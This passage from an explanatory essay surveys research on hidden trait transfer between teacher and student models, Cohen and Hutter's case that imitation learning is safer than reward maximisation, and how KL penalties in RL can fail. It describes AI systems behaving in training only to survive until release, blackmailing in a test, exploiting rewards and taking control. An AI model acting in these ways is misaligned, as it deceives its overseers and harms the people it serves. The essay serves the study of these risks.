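Deleting the suspicious reasoning may still not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it generate number sequences, and trained a student on them. The student developed the same preference. Teachers with harmful tendencies could pass them on in the same way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A filter removes any visible reference to the trait, the student trains on 10,000 sequences, and 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" test whether it has picked up the trait.

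Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that both start with the same parameters and a small change Δ turns one of them into the teacher. Let J be the matrix that says how a change in the parameters changes the outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. How far this goes in the direction of Δ depends on

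Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is never negative. Copying the teacher's outputs on any subject therefore moves the student towards the teacher's other traits, or at worst leaves it where it was. If the two start from different parameters, the calculation offers no such guarantee.

Using a different base model is no longer a sure protection against this transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, from October 2026, reports transfer between models with different starting parameters, pretraining text, sizes and architectures. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had attributed the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small set of added parameters, but the October paper found transfer without it. Most of these experiments used simple traits, however, and Cloud and colleagues say it remains unclear how more complex ones would spread, according to Nature Asia's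 summary of the 2026 *Nature* version of their paper.

Demonstrations from an earlier version of the same model, like those behind Beam, should cause less forgetting than demonstrations from another source, but this kind of teacher also passes on hidden traits most readily. If the earlier version had a habit of misleading customers, the student might learn it even if every misleading refund were removed from the demonstrations.

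### Is imitation safer than reward?

Despite these problems, some researchers consider imitation a much safer way to build a very capable system than maximising reward. Cohen and Hutter (2025) make this case about the risk of human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. "No human has ever gained total control over humanity", they write, and few people who did would let everyone die. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very poorly, and a highly capable imitator should imitate them well. A system that maximises reward has no such tie to human behaviour. It may understand perfectly well what people want, but it chooses actions by their reward.

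An earlier theoretical result supports the argument for imitators that can ask the demonstrator for help. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) analyse a learner that asks less and less often. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, there is a limit on how likely it can become with the learner in charge. Ordinary SFT lacks this safeguard because the student cannot ask for help in an unfamiliar situation.

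Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which involve something inside the imitator taking over its behaviour. Krueger, for example, suggested in 2019 that an imitator might learn to "achieve this goal in the best possible way" rather than "achieve it as a person would", because the former is often a simpler description of people's actions. Cohen and Hutter reply that even very careful people don't behave like that. Support workers don't seize control of a bank to make sure that a refund goes through, and an imitator clever enough to do so could tell that a person wouldn't.

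Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 how a network might come to contain an agent with its own goals, which behaves well in training only to survive until release. Cohen and Hutter think this unlikely in an imitator. They argue that the agent's only useful function during training would be to pass along the output of whatever part of the network predicts human behaviour. A fixed connection would do that equally well, so training should gradually remove the agent. They add that the agent would have no evidence that its choices affect the outside world. They do not regard their case as conclusive. The argument about evidence holds for behaviour cloning, where the recording continues in the same way whatever the student predicts, but it is weaker once the student practises with real tools and sees the results.

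The argument also doesn't rule out fraud or blackmail, since people commit both and a faithful imitator of people will sometimes do so too. Cohen and Hutter discuss Branwen's 2022 worry that a model might come to see itself as a character in a story about a dangerous AI. They answer that a human author can't write a plan that would really take over the world, so an imitator of one couldn't either. That answer doesn't extend to blackmail, because any author can write a blackmail note. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude 4 treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it.

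Real students also imitate imperfectly. An agent that drifts from the expert's histories may do something no expert would, such as refunding a stranger. This is far less serious than extinction, but the safety argument relies on accurate imitation, and imitation is least accurate in unfamiliar situations. Students now also copy much of their behavior from other models. If the teacher learned by RL to exploit its reward, a perfect copy will exploit it too, even in ways that people never have.

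Developers seldom stop at imitation. Many go on to train the model with RL and try to keep the benefit of imitation by adding a penalty, based on the KL divergence, for moving away from the imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this can fail. For example, a trustworthy person might never issue a refund without the customer's agreement, but if the imitator is uncertain what she would do in an unusual case, it might give that action a probability of one in a thousand. A student that always takes the action then has a divergence from the imitator of log(1,000), or about 6.9. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the penalty is 0.69, and RL will favour the action whenever it earns more than that in extra reward. The student's divergence from the person herself would be infinite, because she would never take the action.

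More demonstrations of ordinary refunds would leave the imitator unsure about unusual ones, which a strong RL agent has a reason to seek out. Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, so its doubt no longer counts as permission. In the shop, the agent would pass the unusual refund to a support worker, whose decision could then serve as a new demonstration.
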